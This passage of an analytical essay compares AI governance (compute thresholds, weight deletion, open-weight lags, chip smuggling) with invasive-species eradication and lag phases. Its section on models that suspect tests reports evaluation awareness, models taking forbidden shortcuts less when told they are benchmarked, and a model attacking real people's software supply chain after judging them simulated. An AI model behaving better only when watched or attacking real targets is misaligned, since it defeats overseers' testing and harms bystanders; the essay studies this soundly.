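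Barnett's paper is about whether major governments could still restrain AI if they later came to see further development as unacceptably risky. It doesn't call for a halt now. Governments would use the measures Scher and colleagues proposed: a compute threshold for training, monitored data centres and limits on research. They would also track new chips from the factory to those data centres, and each state would have to let its rivals verify its compliance. People could keep running existing models, provided none was "catastrophically dangerous".

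That term covers any model that can cause a catastrophe, can substantially help to develop another model that could, or could be modified to do either. A model that speeds up AI research might therefore qualify long before it could hurt anyone directly. Barnett wrote in June 2026 that existing systems were not catastrophically dangerous, but governments would have to repeat that judgement for every new model.

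Governments that only wanted to slow or steer AI would need many of the same tools, because they too would have to know who was training which models. These tools would matter less to governments that rely on lawsuits or companies' own safety reports.

### Why training is easier to restrain than use

Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, but the finished model can run on a handful. If it needs eight, a data centre that trained it on 100,000 GPUs could run 12,500 copies at once, and a small company with eight GPUs could run one. Preventing use is therefore harder than preventing training, because inspectors have to watch small sites like this company's as well as a few very large data centres.

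This is why Barnett wants governments to be able to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. Once it is trained, they would have to check what people run, either by looking for forbidden work or by making sure that chips run only approved models. A model that can do AI research would be especially hard to contain, since people could use it to find better training methods without another large training run. The distinction between training and running a model may also become less clear, because developers can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. Doing this on a dangerous scale may still take a large data centre.

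A government could order the developer to delete a dangerous model. The developer might well comply, but it could not prove to a rival state that no copy survived. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on many chips, and the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. California's divers also struggled to show that they had removed all the seaweed. However, they could hide plastic fronds to measure how much a search missed, and the seaweed had no owner who might want to keep some.

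When a company withdraws a model that runs only on its own servers, customers can no longer misuse it, even if a copy remains in storage. That may be enough for a government that doesn't need to be certain the model is gone for good. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, counts withdrawal among the options that developers lose permanently once they publish the weights.

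### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett describes 15 developments, in four groups, that could remove governments' ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each development would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Developers or states defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips; governments can't track new ones | |
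| Compute thresholds | | Developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail | Training methods become more efficient; new kinds of AI need far less training compute, or gain more from longer running |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can sustain itself |
| Political feasibility | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change | |

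Barnett has no past cases from which to calculate these ratings, so they are judgements. The five developments he considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or files, which people can easily keep and copy. Most of those he considers reversible are decisions that political leaders could change. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

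The hardware ratings depend on how far the chips have spread. If a state hides many chips in a few secret facilities, a later government can reveal them. If thousands of owners hold them, Barnett thinks the spread might be effectively irreversible, although he rates it only "difficult" in his table. He calls the failure of monitoring reversible because states could fall back on cruder checks. As a last resort, they could disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, but everyone would then lose the use of existing models too.

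Restrictions on research would be easier to enforce while few people can advance the leading models, because a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret. That advantage would largely disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

The separate ratings understate the danger, because one failure can lead to another. Barnett lists eight of the other 14 developments that could directly lead to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model. A state that refuses inspection for three years can allow it in the fourth, but if someone trains such a model in those three years, governments can't reliably undo that.

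### How quickly a compute threshold loses its force

The most predictable of these threats is algorithmic progress. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If it falls r-fold each year, a D-fold drop takes

log D / log r years.

If a model today needs 100 times more compute than a small, unmonitored group of chips can supply, the group could run it in about 4.2 years if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, or in about 13 months if it falls by a factor of 60. The range that Scher and colleagues would monitor, from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, is also 100-fold, so a model at the top would fall below the range in the same 13 months at the faster rate, instead of about four years.

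Much of the range comes from differences in method. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is about 2.7-fold a year, with a margin of error from about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of two- to six-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead compared older models with newer ones that matched them using less compute, and found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold. The median was about 10-fold, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable because there were so few data points.

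Anson Ho, writing in 2026 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also guesses 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. At that rate, the 100-fold drop takes two years. He warns that developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and that the estimates don't fully capture improvements in the later stages of training, which have become much more important.

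The headline rates may also be wrong for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an estimated 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a gain that could be as little as 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is less than chips improved over the same period. Most of the measured gain came from the switch to transformers, which helps large runs much more than small ones. Dangerous training may therefore take longer to become possible on a desktop computer than the headline rates imply. But this is weak evidence about the thresholds that governments might use, since 10²² FLOP is a million times more than 10¹⁶.

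Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may however let later developers use much less compute than the first developer did. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Preventing the first model from being built would also deny imitators this shortcut.

### How far open-weight models trail

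A developer can still withdraw a dangerous model until somebody publishes or steals its weights. The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of how long this option lasts for a given level of ability.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after the first public closed model with the same score on a common index each major open-weight model became available. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. It still led the open-weight models on 3 December, and the lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases also started a few months behind, with lags between 71 and 130 days.

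Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading models by four months on average since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months when it compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Models small enough to fit on a consumer's graphics chip took a little longer, but as of August 2025 they matched the leading models within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

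The gap between open-weight and closed models seems somewhat wider for hacking. AISI found in mid-2026 that recent open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's result for a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the figures don't show whether the gap has widened again.

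All these lags count from the public release of a closed model. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lags may be longer if counted from when a company first had the capability. People preparing defences can use that extra time only if the company tells them about the model.

GLM-5.3 is also a good example of rediscovery. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and limited access to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that within five months the Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, which could also do this. The paper was written for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, and on Epoch AI's measure GLM-5.3 had probably not fully caught up with Mythos Preview. Even so, the capability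 became available to download although Anthropic had kept its own weights private.

### Who has the chips

Barnett calls the concentration of the chip supply chain "a governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it. A few factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. New manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature, so the supply chain is likely to stay concentrated for some time.

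Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By that measure, AI hardware has become easier to monitor. But a dangerous training run needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's total they make up, and the amount of compute owned by everyone else must have grown even though their share fell from 37% to 29%. The world's total only had to rise by more than 28% to offset that fall, and it must have risen far more, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that the best-known developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's compute at the end of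 2025.

Smuggling makes some chips much harder to find. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s there by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the AI compute in China. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. An earlier estimate from CNAS (2025), an American think tank, had a median of 140,000 chips for 2024.

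Trade records also point to smuggling. China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of such exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. On 3 December 2026 the head of Nvidia, which designs the H100, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips. He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

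If the estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips is about right, there would be enough for six clusters of 100,000. Nobody has shown that the chips are grouped this way, and many may be in commercial data centres that inspectors could find with China's cooperation. Without that cooperation, governments could not rely on sales records to locate the chips.

### The conditions for eradication applied to AI

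Bomford and O'Brien's six conditions for eradicating an animal can serve as a checklist for AI. The results differ between copies of a particular model and the capability itself, which other developers can recreate. Bomford and O'Brien wrote about vertebrates, so applying their conditions to AI is an inference.

Removing copies of a model faster than people make them is easy while one company holds them all, but probably hopeless once thousands of people have downloaded them. A python's offspring take years to mature, whereas a copied file is ready at once and exactly as capable as the original. Weights are easier to control than pythons in one respect, because they don't multiply unless people copy them, at least so far. People also stop using old models, and few would choose the best open-weight model of 2024 today. But they usually switch to something more capable, and a forgotten copy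 on a disk, like a seed in the soil, can still be used years later.

Preventing new arrivals is the hardest condition of eradication to meet for an AI capability, because rediscovering the capability takes less compute each year. The sea limits new arrivals on an island, but the only comparable barrier for AI is control over chips. Chip controls work for capabilities that still need a huge data centre and become less effective as the compute needed falls.

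Eradication also fails if some of the population is out of reach. Copies of an AI model may be on offline machines, in military facilities or in countries that refuse to cooperate. A government could shut down the public websites that distribute the model, which would affect most casual users, but anyone who had saved a copy could keep and share it.

Large data centres are easy to detect because they use a lot of power and show up in satellite images, so Barnett thinks states could check sensitive sites partly from outside. A copy of a model's weights has neither of these signs, so inspectors would find it much easier to notice a large-scale attempt to retrain a lost capability than to find the last copy of an old model.

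The cost condition favours eradication when the spending eventually stops. With model weights it might never stop, because nobody could confirm that the last copy was gone, so inspectors would have to keep watching. Removing most copies might still be worthwhile if the aim was to make the model harder for criminals to get, but a government should then budget for permanent control.

Public support for reversing the spread of an AI capability is doubtful because many people want what AI can do. Some invasive species also have supporters, such as the anglers who wanted trout in alpine lakes, but demand for AI is much broader, with paying customers across the whole economy. Open-weight models are useful to people who need to keep data private or adapt a model to their own work. Mozilla reports that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against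 one. They might decide differently after a disaster, but the weights people had already downloaded would still be in circulation.

### Prevention, eradication and control

Prevention includes stopping a dangerous training run before it starts and keeping the supply of chips concentrated. To keep it concentrated, Barnett would use export controls on chipmaking machines and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. He would also require new chips to report their location. These measures don't stop AI development, and he expects them to impose relatively little burden now while keeping the option of restraint open. They would do nothing about a dangerous model that somebody had already published.

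Removing unmonitored chips is the closest match to eradication. Chips don't reproduce, people can't download them, and new ones come from a few factories that governments can watch. If governments closed the smuggling routes, each chip they recovered would leave fewer unmonitored, and the rest would eventually wear out. Removal would still need the cooperation of the states where the chips are, and it would get harder as training required fewer chips.

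Withdrawing a closed model also looks like eradication, but only of that model, since rivals can still build their own. The developer knows where the model is running and can switch it off, which is a bit like clearing a pest from a greenhouse, where eradication campaigns usually succeed. Other states, however, have only the developer's word that the weights are gone.

Keeping weights on guarded servers contains a capability only until someone leaks them or a competitor publishes an equally good model. The lag figures suggest that, at the current pace, a competitor usually publishes one within several months.

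Once a dangerous model's weights are public, the remaining measures are forms of impact reduction, not prevention or eradication. Websites can refuse to host the model, cloud companies can refuse to run it, and the owners of vulnerable systems can repair them. People would have to keep up these measures for as long as the model could do harm.

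## Whether a quiet period is a warning or a sign of safety

A newly introduced species often stays rare for years and does no visible harm. People who favour early action see those years as the best chance to remove it, while those who would rather wait see them as a sign that it may be harmless. A similar question arises when an AI model passes its safety tests. The answer depends on how many harmful species or models seem harmless at first, and on whether anyone would notice that the harm was about to begin.

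Ecologists call the quiet period before an invader spreads rapidly a lag phase. Crooks (2005), in *Lag times and exotic species*, warned that lags can make managers misjudge an invader and "miss critical windows for action". He advised them to assume that any invader may do harm, because even long, steady behaviour can be a poor guide to what it will do next.

### Why a species may stay rare for years

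Some lags are just the early part of ordinary growth. Suppose ten plants double in number every year. There will be 10,240 after ten years and about 10.5 million after twenty. On a graph of all twenty years, the first ten look flat because the population at year ten is only a thousandth of its final size. The population seems to explode in the second decade, although its growth rate never changed.

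Other lags last longer than ordinary growth can explain. An Allee effect may hold back a population whose members are too scattered to find mates. A species may also spread only after a mutation or a new mix of genes makes it better suited to local conditions. *Microbiome transfer from native to invasive species may increase invasion risk* suggests that invasive species may also benefit from microbes they pick up from native ones.

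A quiet period can also end because the surroundings change. The Eurasian collared dove went through a lag of about 200 years as it spread through Syria and Turkey. *Population growth lags in introduced species* reports that researchers attribute its later expansion to a changing climate and the growth of human-altered land.

A species can also be common in one place and absent everywhere else. People brought a ground beetle to Port-Couvreux, in the Kerguelen Islands of the southern Indian Ocean, in 1913. *Spotlight on the invasion of a carabid beetle on an oceanic island* reports that in 1939 an entomologist found many of the beetles there but none at several other sites in the archipelago. The spongy moth similarly took about 20 years to spread 500 metres from where it first escaped in the United States.

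The length of a lag varies a lot between groups. The beetle study cites an average of 11.8 years for 35 non-native insects. Aagaard and Lockwood (2013) found lags of 8 to 39 years, averaging 17 years, in 15 of the 17 introduced bird species they examined in Hawaii.

Trees and shrubs can take much longer to start spreading. Kowarik (1995), in *Sind nichteinheimische Pflanzenarten ein Problem für den Naturschutz?*, found that 184 non-native woody species in Berlin and the surrounding state of Brandenburg first spread by themselves an average of 147 years after people first planted them. He thought that wartime destruction had helped some of them by leaving open ground with few competing plants, and that warmth-loving species had benefited from a warming climate and the heat of the city. He also wrote that it might be only a matter of time before the foxglove tree spread in Berlin, and a footnote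 records the first wild one there on 7 October 1995.

The 147-year figure covers only species that eventually spread, so it doesn't mean that every garden shrub will escape given enough time. It also measures the time from planting to the first wild growth, whereas many ecologists use "lag" for the time between a species' establishment in the wild and its rapid spread. After Kowarik's lag ends, a plant may do no harm for a long time, or may never do any.

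### The spiny water flea in Lake Mendota

In the autumn of 2009, a small crustacean called the spiny water flea turned up in remarkably large numbers in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin. Scientists had been sampling the lake's plankton routinely, so they at first assumed the species had just arrived.

Walsh and colleagues (2016), however, found two overlooked water fleas in archived samples from before 2009. They also found the animal's tail spines in layers of lake mud dating back to 1994, give or take five years. They concluded that the population had survived for at least a decade at numbers too low for the sampling to detect. An unusually cool summer then allowed it to multiply, according to *Nine Lessons about Aquatic Invasive Species*, a review from the lake research programme. The huge bank of eggs it laid has kept its numbers high since.

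Routine sampling could easily have missed the spiny water flea. *Rewriting the history of the invasive spiny water flea in North America* cites an estimate that a typical lake may need to hold several million of the animals before nets catch any. Since most of them reproduce without mating, ten eggs can found a fast-growing population. A population of ten would need about 18 doublings to reach three million, and people relying on nets might see nothing until then.

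*The Invasion Ecology of Sleeper Populations* (Spear, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) defines a sleeper population as one that stays rare for years or decades, with negligible impact, and then surges when the environment changes. The trigger can be hard to guess. In one European lake the water flea also stayed rare for decades, but there it increased when warmer weather lengthened the growing season. A manager who learned from that lake to watch for warm years would have looked for the wrong sign in Wisconsin.

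The water flea may have been quiet elsewhere for much longer. By most accounts, it reached North America in ships' ballast water around the 1980s. But *Early presence of Bythotrephes cederströmii* (2021) reports remains in mud from four lakes in Minnesota and Ontario that suggest it was there by the early 1900s. The remains were sparse until about 1990 and then increased in all four lakes. One jaw came from a layer laid down before 1650, which is hard to reconcile with an arrival by cargo ship. Either the accepted history is badly wrong or some of the remains are in the wrong layers, and the paper's subtitle raises both possibilities with the phrase "evidence or artifact". Mendota's history is more secure because the archived animals support the evidence from the mud.

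Lake Mendota is also a case that people studied because the population surged. Jake Vander Zanden, who worked on the Mendota research, told the University of Wisconsin that sleeper populations are "smoldering like embers" and that many never do the kind of harm that would make them "invasive". Researchers don't write a paper about each population that never becomes invasive.

### Lags that exist only in the records

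Few people survey a plant carefully before it becomes a problem, so ecologists often reconstruct its spread from herbaria, which are collections of dried and dated plants. These records can show a lag that never happened. Suppose a weed always makes up 1% of the plants growing in a region. If botanists collect 200 specimens in one decade and 5,000 in a later one, about 2 of the first group and 50 of the second will be the weed. The weed will seem to have spread rapidly after a quiet period, only because botanists collected more plants.

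In *Lag-phases in alien plant invasions*, Aikio, Duncan and Hulme (2010) tried to separate real lags from such artefacts, using records from New Zealand. Larkin (2012), who later used their method, explains that it corrects for changes in collecting effort and is better at telling a real lag from a false one. The idea is to compare a plant's records with how much people were collecting at the time. In the example above, the weed's share of records stays at 1%, so the lag disappears.

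To check whether ordinary growth could explain a slow start, Aikio and colleagues estimated how fast each plant spread, how widely it would finally be distributed and the year in which its spread reached a turning point. A growth curve with constant parameters looks flat at the start, so a slow beginning alone doesn't prove that anything was holding the plant back. Osunkoya (2021) notes that some ecologists go further and regard lag phases in general as a mistake that comes from dividing one continuous process into two stages.

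*Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases* (Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens, 2015) criticises existing methods and proposes another. The new method uses the number of records in each year instead of a running total, which can never fall and carries old records forward. It also allows for collecting effort and uses a logarithmic scale, on which steady doubling is a straight line and a lag shows up as a bend where the line becomes steeper. The paper applies this method to 448 combinations of species and region. No statistical method can fully correct for botanists having collected the plants for other reasons, and Larkin warns that such collections only approximate how common a species was.

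The New Zealand lags were shorter than estimates from Australia and Germany, for two reasons according to Enviweb's summary of the research. New Zealand's weeds are mostly soft-stemmed plants, which tend to have shorter lags than woody ones. Many also arrived only in the last 150 years, so an average lag of 147 years, as in Berlin, would hardly be possible there.

In a false lag, the weed has been doubling steadily all along, so its early growth rate gives a manager a fair forecast of its later spread, provided somebody measures it. Aikio and colleagues found that faster-spreading plants tended to end up more widespread, and concluded that a rare plant that is spreading fast may become a serious weed. But if a real lag ends because of a cool summer or a mutation, the growth rate during the quiet years doesn't predict the later spread.

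### What a quiet start is worth as evidence

To judge a quiet newcomer, a manager also needs the base rate, the share of newcomers that turn out to be harmful. The best-known estimate is the tens rule, which the British ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter set out in 1996. Under this rule, about one in ten imported species escapes into the wild, about one in ten of those establishes itself, and about one in ten of the established species becomes a pest. Williamson and Fitter counted anything from 5% to 20% as one in ten.

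Kowarik's figures only partly fit the rule. Of roughly 3,150 non-native woody species planted in Germany, 210, or about 7%, had begun to spread in Berlin and Brandenburg. But of the 182 that had begun to spread in Berlin, 31% had established permanently, three times what the rule predicts. Another 53% were present but not established, and 16% had died out. He named only three of the common species as problems for conservation: the black locust, the black cherry and a hybrid poplar.

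The tens rule fails more clearly for animals. In 2005 Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer tested it on freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between Europe and North America. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those spread. Overall, about one in four introduced species spread, compared with the one in a hundred that the rule predicts. A manager should therefore use a base rate for the specific kind of organism, if there is one.

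As an invented example, suppose 1,000 species arrive and 10% of them, or 100, will eventually prove harmful. Half of the harmful species are quiet at first, and so are all 900 harmless ones. Of the 950 quiet species, 50 will prove harmful, so a quiet species still has about a 5% chance of doing harm, roughly half the 10% chance for all arrivals.

The answer changes a lot with the share of harmful species that start quietly:

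| Harmful species that are quiet at first | Chance that a quiet arrival will prove harmful |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

In the last row, every species starts quietly, so a quiet start is not evidence either way. In the second row, a quiet start is some evidence of safety, but half of the future harm will still come from species that looked harmless. If managers removed all the quiet species, they would remove 18 harmless ones for each harmful one. Both Crooks's advice and the advice to wait for harm are therefore incomplete without some idea of how bad each mistake would be.

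The chance that a quiet species will prove harmful also falls with time. If half of the 50 quiet but harmful species have broken out after 20 years, the chance of harm for those still quiet falls to 2.7%. A long quiet period is more reassuring when lags are usually short. Forty quiet years would be fairly reassuring for a bird in Hawaii, where the longest lag Aagaard and Lockwood found was 39 years, but not for a tree in Berlin.

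Some biologists doubt that anyone can do better than these averages. The paper on microbiome transfer argues that nobody can tell a harmless species from one that will become invasive, because nobody can yet predict lags. Aikio and colleagues' result suggests this is too pessimistic for plants whose rate of spread can be measured while they are still rare.

### Sudden abilities in AI models

AI researchers have had a similar argument about whether abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which appear in larger language models but not smaller ones and could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues listed 137 such abilities, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language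 Models* (2025). Earlier researchers had seen sudden jumps in three-digit addition and in writing programs.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model must produce ten symbols to answer a question and gets a point only if all ten are right. If it gets each symbol right half the time, independently of the others, it will score about 0.1%. At 80% per symbol it will score 11%, at 90% it will score 35%, and at 99% it will score 90%. The model's skill at each symbol may therefore improve steadily while its test score, like the doubling plants, goes through a long quiet period near zero and then shoots up.

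*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts this in a simple formula. Let a model's underlying score be

z = a · log s + b

where s is its scale, a sets how fast the score rises and b is a starting value. If the test records only whether z is above some pass mark, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at that mark even though z rises smoothly. The book recommends checking whether a reported jump survives a change of scoring method, a change in the wording of the questions and a different selection of test cases, and whether anyone can identify a mechanism behind it.

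The 2025 survey lists four tasks on which performance jumped even when models got partial credit: modular arithmetic, questions about chemical elements, French-to-English translation, and writing words in phonetic symbols. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) argues that real transitions occur in small models as well. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concludes that general capabilities tend not to make large, sudden jumps and that dramatic jumps on single tasks are rare. On most tasks where researchers had reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. A jump of that size would still matter to anyone relying on a threshold, since a model could go from failing nearly every time to succeeding about half the time.

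Google DeepMind also points out that a new model seldom uses far more training compute than existing ones. A jump in ability that spans a large increase in compute would therefore be spread over several releases, giving people more warning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as contested whether such abilities appear suddenly.

If a cyberattack works only when all ten steps succeed, the harm follows the pass/fail score and may appear suddenly, whatever the cause. The underlying score gives earlier warning, but only if testers break the task into steps and record partial progress. A tester who reports only that a model "failed" can miss that progress, a little like a lake scientist whose nets catch nothing until a population reaches several million animals.

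### Abilities drawn out after release

A model can also become more capable without a change to its weights. Developers can add software, called scaffolding, that lets it search the web, run programs, store notes and try again after a mistake. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British trade association techUK, reports the institute's finding that scaffolding remains a key factor in advancing what AI can do. For example, models that can search or run code are becoming more useful for parts of biological design.

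An invasive species can stay scarce until its environment changes, as the water fleas in Lake Mendota did until a cool summer. A model's capability may similarly stay hidden until someone gives the model better tools. But people actively look for ways to get more out of a model, while nobody was trying to improve conditions for the water fleas. A test before release can therefore show only what a model did with the tools and effort the testers gave it. This is a serious limitation for an open-weight model, because somebody may find a better method after the weights can no longer be withdrawn.

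### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, unlike a water flea that a scientist is counting. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, in which case a test that finds no problems is a poor guide to how the model will behave outside the test.

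Evaluation awareness is now common. On 2 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. Its accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

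A model's output doesn't always reveal that it has detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of six models with a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the probe would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models' internal activity reflects the difference, but not that this affects their behavior. The paper also describes an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model's responses so often stated that it was being tested.

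It is less clear whether evaluation awareness grows predictably with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that it rose smoothly in four model families. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied 11 models more closely spaced in size and found that the trend within a family could be uneven or reversed. The internal signs of awareness were also consistently stronger than anything the models expressed in their behaviour, so counting only the cases where a model mentions being tested probably misses some.

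It matters more how much awareness changes what models do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative test of how often models took a forbidden shortcut in one programming task. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. If runs are independent, a tester who watches ten of them has a 98% chance of seeing at least one shortcut when the rate is 34%, but only about a 52% chance when it is 7%. The test used one artificial task and one wording of the added line, so the effect may be different elsewhere.

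In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results a lot, and true and false descriptions shifted them in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's result, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

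Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. These figures do not show how large the effect on behaviour was. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the behaviour changed.

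Suspicion can also make a model more dangerous. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model often concluded on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

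In the invented example of 1,000 species, a model that hides bad behaviour when it suspects a test corresponds to a harmful species that starts quietly. As the share of dangerous models that do this grows, a clean test gets closer to worthless as evidence of safety. Nobody can yet fill in the numbers for AI, because nobody has counted how many models with a given test record later proved dangerous. Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence even when the model thought the situation wasn't real.

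## What delay costs, and what acting too soon costs

A manager who leaves a newly arrived species alone because it isn't yet causing harm may face much higher costs later, but one who removes it may spend money on a species that would never have done any. Managers can't decide which mistake to risk from base rates alone, because the choice also depends on what each mistake costs. Ecologists have mostly tried to estimate the cost of delay, while economists have paid more attention to the value of waiting.

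### A model of what delay costs

In 2022 Danish Ahmed and colleagues published a model of the "cost of inaction", the extra money lost when people start to manage an invader late. It works in four steps:

1. If nobody manages the invader, the total damage since its arrival follows an S-shaped logistic curve, much like the area occupied on the invasion curve.
2. People start to manage the invader after a delay. Their yearly spending rises to a peak and then falls.
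3. Each dollar of management prevents some amount of damage, which can change over time. The total cost in any year is the remaining damage plus the spending on management, so management pays only if a dollar prevents more than a dollar of damage.
4. The price of a delay is the difference in yearly cost between a late start and an early one, added up over all the years.

The formula for the first step is

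C(t) = K · (1 − e^(−rt)) / (1 + (K/A) · e^(−rt))

where C is the total damage after t years, K is the total it eventually approaches, r is the growth rate and A sets how low the damage starts. Damage in a single year peaks after ln(K/A)/r years. If K is 100, A is 1 and r is 0.1, yearly damage starts at about 0.1, is still below 0.3 after ten years, and reaches 2.5 in year 46 before it dwindles. People who looked only at the first decade would see little reason to act.

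Ahmed and colleagues fitted the model to *Aedes* mosquitoes, some of which carry dengue and yellow fever. They chose this group because it had the fullest run of yearly figures in InvaCost, a database of the reported costs of invasive species. The damage figures start in 1921, but no management spending is recorded until 1976. They estimate that starting in 1976 instead of 1969 cost an extra US$4.57 billion, and that never managing the mosquitoes would have cost US$32.31 billion more than starting in 1969. The late start therefore still avoided 86% of that extra cost.

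In the model, delay costs almost nothing for half a century, and then nearly all of its cost builds up over a short period. A start in late 1973 would have cost about US$0.3 billion more than one in 1969, and a start in late 1980 about US$16 billion more. Each year of delay between late 1973 and late 1980 cost over US$2 billion on average.

The pattern is more believable than the dollar figures, but even the pattern follows largely from the choice of an S-shaped curve. Nobody observed what the mosquitoes would have cost without management, so that figure comes from the curve. Most of the early damage figures were a single average repeated each year, and Ahmed and colleagues replaced them with steadily growing figures that had the same total. They also excluded the two largest management costs, US$1.19 billion in 2012 and US$0.67 billion in 2016, as outliers, and the largest they kept was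 US$0.22 billion. If those two costs were genuine, management was worse value than the model implies.

Two other choices affect the result. The curve implies that yearly damage eventually falls to almost nothing, which is doubtful for a pest like the fire ant. Ahmed and colleagues accept that some invaders' costs may never level off. They also counted the difference as zero in any year when the late start would have been cheaper, which may exaggerate the cost of a short delay. They present the mosquito figures as an illustration, not a general guide to the cost of delay.

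The timing of damage matters too, because economists usually discount future losses. At 3% a year, US$100 of damage counts as US$86 today if it is five years away and US$31 if it is 40 years away. *Temporal distribution of damages are critical determinants of the economic valuation*, a case study of the three most damaging non-native forest pests in the United States, concludes that prevention may be worth much more against species that do damage quickly. A long lag before damage gives managers more time to act but lowers the estimated value of acting early.

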